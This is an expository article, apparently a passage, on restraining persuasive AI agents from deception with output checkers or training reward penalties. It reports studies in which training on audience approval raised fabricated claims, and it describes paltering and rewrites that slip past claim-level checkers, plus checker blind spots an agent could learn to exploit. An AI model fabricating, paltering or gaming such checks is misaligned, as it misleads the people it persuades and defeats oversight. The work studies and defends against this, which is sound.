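# Hard output constraints versus reward penalties for keeping persuasive AI agents truthful

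## Persuasive agents and the two places to enforce truthfulness

A persuasive agent is an AI system trained or instructed to move a person's beliefs or actions towards a chosen goal. Today's persuasive agents run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and then write new text. Such an agent tends to say false things when they persuade, and its developers have two main ways of restraining it. A hard output constraint applies while the agent is in use. A checker (a model or procedure that judges whether a claim or message is deceptive) examines each message, and a message that fails does not go out as written. A reward penalty applies earlier, during training. Whenever the checker detects deception, the developers subtract an amount from the score that training aims to raise.

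Persuasion can be honest or dishonest. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as any influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Their definition covers both open argument from evidence and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They doubt that the two can be clearly separated in practice, since an advocate who picks only the helpful facts falls somewhere between them.

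One example of a persuasive agent is a charity's fundraising chatbot, which asks the public for donations and works from a fact sheet the charity has approved. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar chatbot in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations for Save the Children by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Each participant had a £1 bonus to give or keep. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

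The same researchers also tested chatbots that argue about politics. The models moved people's agreement with British policy proposals by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. Most of the effect faded within months. Belief shift, the change in a listener's stated belief towards the agent's goal, is the usual measure of persuasion and often the reward in training. The third case is a sales agent that writes pitches for products in an online shop, and it has the clearest incentives of the three.

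### How a reward for persuasion shapes a model

A language model writes a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the message is complete. No step checks whether the message is true. The process gives each possible message *m* a probability π(*m* | *x*), where *x* is the situation (the instructions, the fact sheet and the conversation so far). The full set of these probabilities is the model's policy.

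Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and score. In outline, the model writes several messages for the same situation, and each message receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that messages with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less so. Many repetitions follow. For a persuasive agent the obvious reward is

reward = belief after the message − belief before it.

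Jones and Bergen point out that this lets developers reward persuasive output directly, and that a model could find methods of persuasion that its developers never thought of.

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose a donor's stated willingness to give is 40 out of 100, and either a true statement from the fact sheet or an invented statistic raises it to 55. Both messages earn a reward of 15, so training strengthens both equally. Now suppose the invented statistic raises willingness to 59, because the model can tailor it to the donor without regard to the record. The model first writes the invented version 10 per cent of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that version by 1.5. Although nobody asked for a false claim, the invented version's share reaches 46 per cent after five rounds and about 86 per cent after ten.

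A reward for belief shift could still favour truth if listeners noticed inventions and discounted them, but there is little sign that they do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These are associations, and the models were told to persuade through information and were not trained on listeners' reactions in the experiment. Still, they suggest that a reward built from listeners' reactions contains little information about accuracy. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), invented claims rose from about one to more than six per game after training on belief shift alone in simulated trials.

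### "Moloch's Bargain"

An earlier experiment also covers sales and politics, but with social media instead of charity fundraising. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour.

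For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty audience members with different personalities, each of whom picked the version they would buy, vote for or like. El and Zou then trained the writing model only on the version that the majority preferred. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, is similar to the procedure above but simpler, because it makes winning messages more probable without directly penalising losing ones. A variant called text feedback also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

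El and Zou measured success by comparing each trained model head-to-head with its untrained version on new material, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. To measure honesty, they had GPT-4o check every message. In sales, it checked for conduct that American consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. In the other two tasks, a message counted as disinformation if it introduced numbers that were not in the source text.

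Share of messages flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (elections and social media), with the trained model's win rate above 50 per cent in brackets, in percentage points, from El and Zou:

| Task and model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
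| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.23% (+3.04) |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.82) | 5.53% (+2.43) |

In five of the six rows, both training methods raised the flagged share, and text feedback nearly tripled it for Qwen on social media. In one pitch, the model advertised a watch case before training without mentioning its material. After text feedback, it praised the case's soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

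Llama's social media posts were an exception, since they became more popular and contained fewer invented numbers. Qwen's sales pitches were another. Roughly 15 in 1,024 were flagged as dishonest, up from roughly 9, but simulated buyers' preference for them barely increased.

The figures in the paper's abstract also need care because they combine results from different training methods and models. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure is for Llama after text feedback. After rejection fine-tuning, sales rose by 6.26 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent. After text feedback, sales rose by 5.93 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.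 The rises in deception and disinformation are also relative, so the 14.0 per cent rise is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches.

A simulated audience is a weak stand-in for customers and voters. Some of the twenty personalities were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 per cent on average, but the average change in election disinformation fell to zero. They also tested one trained model, Llama, on people. Participants preferred the product descriptions it wrote after text feedback to those it wrote before training in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), so the gain in appeal carried over to human readers. Misrepresentation can hardly have been the main cause of that gain, unless the test missed most instances, because the share flagged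 for it had grown by only a third of a percentage point. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

The experiment suggests that training on audience approval often lets false claims increase, by amounts that depend heavily on the model and the task. It provides much weaker evidence that false claims are what win approval.

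### False statements, lies, deception and paltering

A checker would need different information to apply each of these words, although people often use them interchangeably. Suppose a sales agent is selling a used car with a faulty transmission. It tells a buyer that the car has had one owner, because the dealer's records say so, but the car has had two. The agent's statement is false but not a lie, because the agent was relying on the records.

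Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, which is that a liar tells someone something the liar believes to be false and intends that person to believe it. The sales agent lies if its records show the fault and it says that the transmission works perfectly. The statement is a lie even if it convinces no one, or if it turns out to be true because a mechanic repaired the transmission that morning without updating the records.

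Deception depends partly on what the listener believes. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) proposed a formal definition for learning agents, which *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates in three conditions. An agent *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* has a false belief about φ, and *S* does not believe φ. Suppose the sales agent offers test drives only on a short, flat route where the transmission fault does not show. If the buyer concludes that the transmission is sound and buys the car, the agent has deceived the buyer without stating anything false.

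The definition infers belief and intention from behaviour, so it can be applied to machines. *T* believes φ if *T* acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would have acted differently on observing φ to be false. *S* intends to bring about an outcome if *S* would be content with a different policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender stands or retreats. The defender scores 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the move that suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreat. Retreating would reveal the weakness and bring on an attack, for a score of 1, so the weak defender stands, escapes attack and scores 2. If the attacker were certain not to attack, retreating would score 3 and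 the weak defender would prefer it. It therefore stands only to prevent the attack, so the bluff counts as intentional.

Paltering is harder to catch because every sentence in it is true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from keeping silent about a relevant fact. Asked about the transmission, the sales agent might reply that a mechanic inspected the car last month and that the car has since covered 200 miles of motorway. Both statements are true, but the mechanic's report described the fault. This is not a lie on the traditional definition, because the agent believes each sentence, though some philosophers count any statement made in order to deceive as a lie. A successful palter meets all three conditions for deception.

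Applying any of this to a language model raises the question of whether the model believes or intends anything, which Jones and Bergen describe as unsettled. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, set intention aside and ask whether a system's signals systematically induce false beliefs, change what the receiver does and benefit the system. They distinguish this from hallucination, which is content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source and does not benefit the system through the receiver's actions. Training on belief shift blurs that distinction. The silicone watch case may have begun as a careless guess, but if the guess attracts buyers, training makes it more probable. It therefore helps to use the term "fabrication", which requires no view of the model's mind. A fabrication is a factual claim with no support in the evidence that the agent received, and a checker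 can look for one by comparing the message with the fact sheet.

### Where each method acts

The life of a persuasive agent runs through four stages:

1. Developers train a general language model on large quantities of text.
2. They may train it further to persuade. The model writes messages, a real or simulated listener reacts, and the reward adjusts the policy. The reward penalty acts here. In its simplest form the reward becomes belief shift − λ × (number of detected deceptions), where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much one detected deception costs.
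3. They write the agent's instructions and release it.
4. The agent drafts a message to an actual person. The hard output constraint acts here, between the draft and the person.

Suppose an AI fundraising agent drafts the claim that £5 vaccinates a whole village, which nothing in its fact sheet supports. A working output constraint keeps the claim from reaching the donor but doesn't change the model's policy, so the model is just as likely to draft the same claim for the next donor. A working reward penalty trains the model to draft such claims rarely, but it can't block one that still appears in use. Both methods fail if the checker wrongly accepts the claim.

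The options also depend on access to the model's training. Hackenburg and colleagues made their fundraiser by instructing a finished commercial model, so they skipped the second stage. A charity that did the same could check the outgoing messages, but it would have no training reward from which to subtract a penalty.

Such a charity would probably first try adding a line to the instructions telling the agent to be truthful. This is a weaker measure than either of the others. The instruction is part of the situation *x* on which the policy depends, so it can make false claims less likely. But it doesn't block any messages or change the training reward, so an invented claim still receives the same reward as a true one with equal effect. El and Zou told their sales agents to stay true to the product description and gave similar instructions to the campaign and social media agents. The increases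 in false claims occurred with these instructions in place. Since every agent had such an instruction, the experiment doesn't show how many more false claims the models would have made without it.

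## Defining a violation and building the checker

Both methods depend on the checker, so developers must first define what counts as a violation. They choose how much text to judge at once, what to judge it against, and what form the verdict takes.

### The unit, the standard and the verdict

A violation can be defined at the level of a single claim, a whole message or the belief the listener ends up with. For example, the sales agent's palter about the faulty transmission consisted of two true statements. A claim-level checker compares each with the records and passes both. A message-level checker reads the whole reply alongside the buyer's question and judges whether it misleads. A belief-level checker measures whether the buyer has become more confident that the transmission is sound.

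A checker can compare a claim with a closed evidence set (a fixed list of facts, such as a charity's fact sheet), the results of a web search or the agent's own beliefs. These standards can give different results for the same claim. For example, if a dealer's records wrongly say a car has had one owner, and the agent believes and repeats this, the claim matches both the records and the agent's beliefs, but a search of a public vehicle register could show that it is false.

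Checking a claim against the model's own beliefs comes closest to the traditional definition of lying, and it excuses honest mistakes. Developers can ask the model whether its claim is true, but the answer is unreliable. Wei and colleagues asked models about claims the models had invented while playing a prosecutor. The models accepted more of these claims as true when asked mid-argument than when asked separately, and training for persuasion made them worse at recognising invented claims.

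The simplest verdict is yes or no. A checker can also produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the claim is false, and flag every claim that scores above a threshold. Many fact-checking systems choose among "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough evidence". *MedFact* (2025), a collection of medical claims in Chinese, has five labels, including "partially supported".

Merging labels can have side effects if the verdict is used in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions. When every response except a correct answer scored −1, the models almost stopped admitting uncertainty, because "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. Scoring "I don't know" as 0 preserved such admissions.

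### Checking a message claim by claim

Suppose a charity's fact sheet records that it vaccinated 4,000 children in Kenya and Malawi last year, that a dose costs £5 and that a full course takes three doses. Its chatbot drafts this sentence: "Our wonderful nurses vaccinated 4,000 children in Kenya last year, and £5 pays for a full course." A claim-level check has five steps:

1. Split the message into claims. The draft makes one claim about the number of children and another about the cost.
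2. Drop whatever nobody can check. "Wonderful" is an opinion.
3. Retrieve the evidence, which here means finding the relevant lines of the fact sheet.
4. Test whether the evidence supports each claim. The sheet gives 4,000 for two countries together, so it doesn't support that figure for Kenya alone. It contradicts the claim about cost, since a full course costs £15.
5. Decide. Both claims fail.

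A language model can carry out every step, but it can make errors at each one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows how splitting can change a claim's meaning. In its example, a sentence says that a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles supports government regulations. If the extracted claim leaves out the podcast's topic, a checker might find that he opposes healthcare regulation and wrongly reject the claim. Splitting also has no natural endpoint. A claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, and then into trivial claims such as "California exists". The number of violations in a message therefore depends partly on how finely the checker splits it.

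People don't fully agree about which sentences are checkable either. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction system, Claimify, also drops any sentence whose ambiguity it cannot resolve from the context, even if part of the sentence is clear and checkable. This is sensible for a fact-checker designed to avoid misquoting people, but in a checker that restrains a persuasive agent, it would let vague falsehoods through. Developers might do better to flag such sentences for rewriting.

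Checkers usually test a claim against the evidence by prompting a language model. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), each model received a claim and five evidence sentences, with instructions to ignore outside knowledge and watch for numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately", the details the charity's chatbot got wrong.

### How accurate automated checking is

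The accuracy of fact-checking systems depends heavily on the material they check. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on four collections of claims. One of the systems, SANCTUARY, came second in a 2025 fact-checking competition that limited entrants to freely downloadable models and modest hardware.

Share of claims that SANCTUARY labelled correctly, from Usmanova and colleagues:

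| Claims | Evidence to search | SANCTUARY | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC: political and general claims | 32,818 web documents | 70.9% | 27.9% |
| SciFact: biomedical claims written by experts | 5,183 research abstracts | 70.2% | 33.4% |
| ClimateFEVER: public claims about climate | 5,240 Wikipedia pages | 44.6% | 24.2% |
| ClimateCheck: social media posts about climate | 394,269 research abstracts | 37.0% | 34.9% |

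Finding the right evidence is a large part of the problem. The researchers also gave 63 of the AVeriTeC claims to a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It labelled 87.3 per cent correctly with evidence that human annotators had selected, but only 38.1 per cent with passages from a simple keyword search. With no evidence it reached 81.0 per cent, so the keyword-search passages made it less accurate. It may have done well without evidence because it remembered some of these claims from its training, which would be little help in checking claims about a small charity's accounts.

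Some of the apparent errors come from the benchmarks' labels. Two AI annotators reviewed 40 of the systems' mistakes, and both judged the official label wrong or debatable in 38 per cent of them.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models working from memory had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1, with all six ratings weighted equally. Web search improved the scores moderately. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best score to 0.90, but each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could succeed by finding the right summary and copying the verdict.

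Even the simpler choice between "supported" and "not supported" is difficult. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the best system averaged 71.4 per cent balanced accuracy across six settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The system split each claim into smaller ones and accepted the original only if every part passed.

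### Why a closed fact sheet makes checking easier

A short fact sheet fits into the checker's input, so the checker doesn't have to search for evidence. Any factual claim that the sheet doesn't support is a fabrication by definition. On the open web, finding no support for a claim may mean only that the search failed. Political argument also involves disputed statistics, forecasts and value judgements, on which reliable sources can disagree.

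Wei and colleagues chose simulated trials for this reason. Their cases come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which divides the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913 into separate items of evidence. The model playing the prosecutor may use only those items. In one case it presented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video, and the checker could identify both as inventions because neither was on the list of evidence.

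The checker still needed careful instructions, because a language model couldn't reliably find fabrications when Wei and colleagues simply asked it to. Under their final instructions, the checker matches the argument to numbered evidence items, with a short quotation for each, then lists any named person, object, document, date or number that isn't in any item. It puts unjustified conclusions and doubtful cases in a separate list that doesn't count as fabrication, so the reported number of fabrications is probably low.

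In 30 trials, human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of the checker's verdicts across all 11 kinds of misconduct in the study, and with 91 per cent of its verdicts on the six most common kinds. These rates are encouraging, but the reviewers saw the checker's verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. None of the 30 trials came from models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most.

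A closed fact sheet also has limits. The checker accepts claims that repeat an error in the sheet, and it flags true facts that the charity forgot to include. Long sheets may bring back some of the difficulty of searching, since *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on how the evidence is organised in the model's input.

### What error rates mean for blocking

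Suppose a persuasive agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The checker catches 90 per cent of the false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones. It therefore catches 45 false claims, misses 5, and wrongly flags 47 or 48 of the 950 true claims. Only about half of the 92 or 93 claims it flags are false.

If the checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of true claims, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 46 per cent of messages that contain 12 true claims (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). A rule that blocks whole messages would therefore stop almost half of these truthful messages. A rule that blocks single claims would remove an average of 0.6 claims per message and send the rest. To stop no more than 5 per cent of truthful 12-claim messages, a whole-message rule would need a checker that wrongly flags only about 0.4 per cent of true claims.

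Whole-message blocking stops slightly more falsehoods. If one of the 12 claims is false, it gets past a single-claim rule 10 per cent of the time and a whole-message rule 6 per cent of the time. The whole-message figure is lower because a false alarm about another claim sometimes stops the message.

If the checker produces scores, developers can trade misses against false alarms by moving the threshold. The middle row below shows the performance of the checker just described, and the other rows show how it might perform at different thresholds.

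Illustrative results for 1,000 claims, 50 of them false:

| Threshold for flagging | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false | Truthful 12-claim messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 15 | 9–10 | 79% | 11% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 47–48 | 49% | 46% |
| Low | 49 | 1 | 190 | 21% | 93% |

A low threshold works better for blocking single claims than for blocking whole messages, especially if a wrongly flagged claim is easy to rewrite. A smaller share of flags will be correct when the agent makes fewer false claims. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, the middle setting would catch 9 of them and raise 49 or 50 false alarms, so about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

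The example assumes a balanced accuracy of 92.5 per cent, which is optimistic. The average in *Distill and Align Decomposition* is 71.4 per cent. A checker that judged both true and false claims correctly at that rate would flag about 308 of the original 1,000 claims, and only 36 of those would be false.

### Random misses and blind spots

The five false claims that the checker misses could be random misses or blind spots. A random miss could happen with any deceptive message, and the checker would often catch the same falsehood on another try. A blind spot is a kind of deception that the checker never catches. Suppose the agent tries a similar falsehood three times. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of going undetected, all three get through once in 1,000 cases, but if the falsehood lies in a blind spot, all three get through every time.

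A checker that catches 90 per cent of falsehoods may miss the rest because they score just below the threshold, or because it has a blind spot where falsehoods score the same as honest claims. Lowering the threshold helps with the first problem but does little about the second. To tell which problem they have, developers need to examine the misses. They can reword each missed claim, run the check again and see whether the misses share a topic or a form.

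Some blind spots come from the checker's instructions. The fabrication check in Wei and colleagues' study ignores statements about what is absent, such as "there is no alibi", although a separate check looks for distortions of the evidence. Claimify's rule about ambiguous sentences would create another blind spot. Such exclusions can reduce false alarms, but they also let an agent tell some kinds of falsehood without risk of detection.

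### True claims and misleading messages

Even a perfect claim-level checker would pass the sales agent's reply about the transmission. The reply never states the false idea that the transmission is sound, so the checker has no false claim to extract. Splitting the reply into claims also removes the buyer's question, which is what makes the two true statements misleading. The checker would, however, flag an agent that gets the inspection date wrong by a day, even though that error probably doesn't mislead the buyer about anything important.

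Fact-checking benchmarks have the same problem. One ClimateFEVER claim is that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras. The Wikipedia evidence is correct but doesn't address the implication that today's warming is natural, and the labelling guidelines don't make clear what the verdict should be. AVeriTeC's closest label to paltering covers conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. No system tested by Usmanova and colleagues had an F1 score above 0.22 on this label, partly because it combines two different problems.

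A message-level checker can consider context, but it has to distinguish fair advocacy from misrepresentation. Wei and colleagues define misrepresentation narrowly in their check. If a witness saw a man of similar build to the defendant near a shop, the prosecutor may argue that this points to the defendant but may not say that the witness identified him. This rule makes verdicts more consistent but allows strained conclusions from accurate evidence. A message-level verdict also may not indicate which sentence to change.

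A belief-level measure compares what the listener believes with the truth, so it does not depend on how the message is worded. Suppose the reply raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the transmission is sound from 50 to 90 per cent. The transmission is faulty, so the buyer's error has grown by 40 percentage points. The measure can therefore catch paltering that every claim-level check would pass. It also separates honest from dishonest persuasion, because an honest message can move a listener towards the agent's goal while making the listener's beliefs more accurate. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, found that one such measure, "belief misalignment", tracked human ratings of deception in 60 dialogues more closely than a count of false statements did (correlations of 0.788 and 0.609).

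Such a measure requires a list of the facts that matter, and the developers must know the truth of each one. If they leave the transmission off the list, the measure misses the deception. Many political opinions can't go on the list, because there is no correct level of support for a tax proposal. The factual beliefs behind an opinion can. The measure also requires knowing what the listener believed before and after the message. Few customers would answer a questionnaire before and after every reply, so researchers often use a language model as a simulated listener, whose reactions may differ from a person's. A listener can also misread a fair message, and the measure then counts an error that the agent did little to cause.

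These requirements are easier to meet in training than in use. Training for persuasion often already involves a simulated listener, which developers can also ask about further facts. An output constraint has to act before the real listener has read anything, so it can only use a prediction of what that person will believe.

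## Blocking or rewriting claims before they are sent

When the checker flags a draft, the system still has to send the listener something. It can correct the draft (verify-and-rewrite) or discard it and generate another (rejection sampling). Constrained decoding instead blocks forbidden words while the model is writing.

Blocking and rewriting can each serve as a hard constraint, but they guarantee only that no claim the checker flags is sent, not that every claim sent is true. Suppose 60 out of 100 drafts contain a false claim. The checker misses 6 of these and wrongly flags 2 of the 40 honest drafts. Of the 44 drafts that pass, 6 are false, so about one in seven messages sent contains a false claim even though the constraint worked as designed. The guarantee also depends on how the software is built. If it sends a draft anyway when the checker times out, the constraint isn't hard.

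### Verify and rewrite

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model drafts a message.
2. The checker splits the draft into claims and tests each one.
3. The model deletes or corrects the claims that fail.
4. The checker tests the revised message from the beginning. If it fails again, the process returns to step 3, and after a fixed number of rounds a prepared message goes out instead.

Applied to the charity's draft about vaccinations, step 3 would change "Kenya" to "Kenya and Malawi" and "£5" to "£15".

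Small repairs are usually safer than large ones, because every new sentence can introduce a new error. *CharDuplex* (2026), a method for building synthetic spoken conversations, instructs its checker to choose the narrowest repair that works and regenerate text only when a local edit can't safely fix the problem. Some of its permitted repairs change the character's instructions to support the claim. This is harmless for an invented character, but for a charity's chatbot it would mean adding the false claim to its fact sheet.

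Some unsupported advertising claims are easier to repair than others. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), human evaluators rejected any text with a selling point that was not on an approved list. One advertisement said that a sealant "Permanently Resists Discoloration", but the approved claim was only that it resists discoloration, so deleting "Permanently" would fix it. Another advertisement promised blue light protection for a product whose list included a "Smart Eye Care Mode". A rewriter would have to replace that claim with the vaguer approved phrase.

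*R^3* (2026), a system for rewriting advertisements that break the rules, requires each rewrite to remove the violation, avoid contradicting the original meaning and leave everything else unchanged. These requirements conflict when the violation is the main point of the advertisement. The sealant text might become "forget about discoloration", which implies the same thing but gives a claim-level checker less to test. *R^3* calls rewrites that appear to follow the rules but still break them "pseudo-compliance".

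Deletion can also make an honest message misleading. Suppose the sales agent writes that a mechanic inspected the car last month and found a fault in the transmission. If the checker wrongly flags the claim about the fault, deleting it leaves only the inspection. The message is now a palter, because it is true but suggests that the mechanic found no problem. A second claim-level check would pass it because the remaining claim is true.

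#### A fact-checked fundraising chatbot

In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) built a version of this procedure for a chatbot that asks for donations to Save the Children. They had noticed that a language model given this task would invent a girl named Maria whom the charity had rescued from poverty. Deleting that story removes the falsehood but also the material meant to persuade the donor.

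Their system, PersuaBot, therefore separates the purpose of each passage from its facts. It labels the passage about Maria "tell an impact story" and checks its claims against text from the charity's website. When the claims fail this check, PersuaBot turns the purpose into a search query, roughly "an inspiring story about how Save the Children saved a child". The search returns a story about Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen, and the model rewrites the whole message around them. If a search finds nothing, PersuaBot drops the passage.

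In the main test, 160 crowdworkers each talked to one of four chatbots while playing a potential donor, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

Results with human users, from Furumai and colleagues:

| Chatbot | Persuasiveness | Claims supported by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 3.9 | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with no checking | 3.5 | 76.1% |
| Chatbot designed for factual accuracy | 3.1 | 88.8% |
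| Hand-designed fundraising chatbot | 3.3 | 79.9% |

PersuaBot is much more accurate than plain GPT-3.5, but its improvement in persuasiveness is less certain. With 40 people per chatbot and widely scattered ratings, the gap of 0.4 is about 1.8 standard errors (if the published spreads are standard deviations), so it could be chance. Nobody in the experiment gave any money. In conversations with simulated users, PersuaBot and the unchecked model received similar persuasiveness ratings.

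The simulated conversations also exposed a problem with deleting claims without replacing them, as the accuracy-focused chatbot did. When that chatbot ran on Llama 3 and recommended travel to Japan to reluctant users, evidence supported only 66.8 per cent of its claims, compared with 80.5 per cent for Llama 3 with no checking. Furumai and colleagues explain that the chatbot was still trying to persuade people but had too few facts, so it added new unfounded claims.

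PersuaBot checks the first draft but sends the rewritten message without the recheck in step 4, so it isn't a hard constraint. Nearly 6 per cent of its claims to human users lacked support. It also skips passages that contain no factual claims, such as opinions. Its evidence came from Save the Children's own website, so "supported" means only that the charity makes the same claim.

### Rejection sampling

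Rejection sampling leaves the drafts alone and chooses among them:

1. The model draws a complete message from its policy.
2. The checker tests it.
3. If the message passes, it goes out. Otherwise the program discards it and draws again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, a fallback message goes out.

Without the limit in step 4, the mathematics is simple. Let *Z* be the probability that a single draft passes, which is the sum of π(*m* | *x*) over all passing messages. The probability of sending message *m* is then

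π(*m* | *x*) / *Z* if *m* passes, and 0 if it doesn't.

This distribution is the original policy restricted to passing messages, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Each draw produces a particular passing message with probability π(*m* | *x*) and some passing message with probability *Z*, so that particular message makes up a share π(*m* | *x*)/*Z* of the passing draws. If one passing message was twice as probable as another before the check, it remains twice as probable afterwards. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained code generation, makes preserving these ratios the goal of any good constraint.

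The average number of drafts needed is 1/*Z*, so it takes two if half of all drafts pass and a hundred if one in a hundred passes. False alarms make even an honest agent write extra drafts. The checker described earlier flags 46 per cent of truthful 12-claim messages, so an honest agent would write an average of 1.85 drafts for each such message it sent.

If the system can draw at most *N* drafts, it sends the fallback with probability (1 − *Z*)^*N*, where *Z* is the probability that a draft passes. If a fifth of drafts pass and the limit is eight, that happens 17 per cent of the time. Raising the limit to 20 reduces this to about 1 per cent but makes waits longer.

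Allowing more drafts can let more false claims through. Suppose a donor asks how much of each donation goes on administration, and the fact sheet doesn't include that figure. The model invents one in every draft, and the checker misses 10 per cent of these inventions at random. The program should send a fallback reply, perhaps "I don't have that figure, but I can tell you where to ask." With a limit of one draft, an invented figure gets through 10 per cent of the time. With a limit of eight, this rises to 57 per cent (1 − 0.9⁸), because each new draft gives the checker another chance to miss the error. A low limit therefore suits questions that the fact sheet doesn't cover. Developers could also have the program check whether the fact sheet covers a question before the model drafts an answer.

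The formula also holds only if every draft comes from the same policy. If the program shows the model the checker's objections, the next draft comes from a different distribution, and the agent may learn from the retries what passes the checker.

### Constrained decoding

Discarding whole messages is wasteful when the error occurs in the fifth word. Constrained decoding acts during generation, token by token:

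1. Developers write a rule that can judge unfinished text. It is often a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string.
2. Before each token, a program works out which tokens would leave at least one permitted way to finish.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest.
4. The model draws from what remains, and the process repeats until the text is complete.

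For the charity's chatbot, the rule might allow only figures from the fact sheet. After a pound sign, the model could write "5" or "15" but not "50". This would prevent the model from inventing a price, without needing retries or a second model to judge the result.

The rule restricts which figures appear but not what the message claims about them. It would allow "£5 pays for a full course" or a claim of 4,000 vaccinations in Kenya alone, because both use only approved figures. The model can also avoid digits and write "half of all children". Developers could tie each figure to a fixed phrase, such as "£15 for a full course of three doses", but as they add such phrases, the agent comes closer to choosing from a list of prepared sentences. A grammar can restrict the form of a claim but has no general way to require that the evidence supports it.

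#### Why masking changes the odds

Masking also does not produce the restricted and rescaled policy that rejection sampling gives. Suppose a message can begin with word A or word B. The model begins with A with probability 0.9, but only 10 per cent of the messages that begin with A are permitted. It begins with B with probability 0.1, and every message that begins with B is permitted.

| First word | Original probability | Chance of a permitted ending | Both together | Exact restriction | Masking |
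|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 47% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 53% | 10% |

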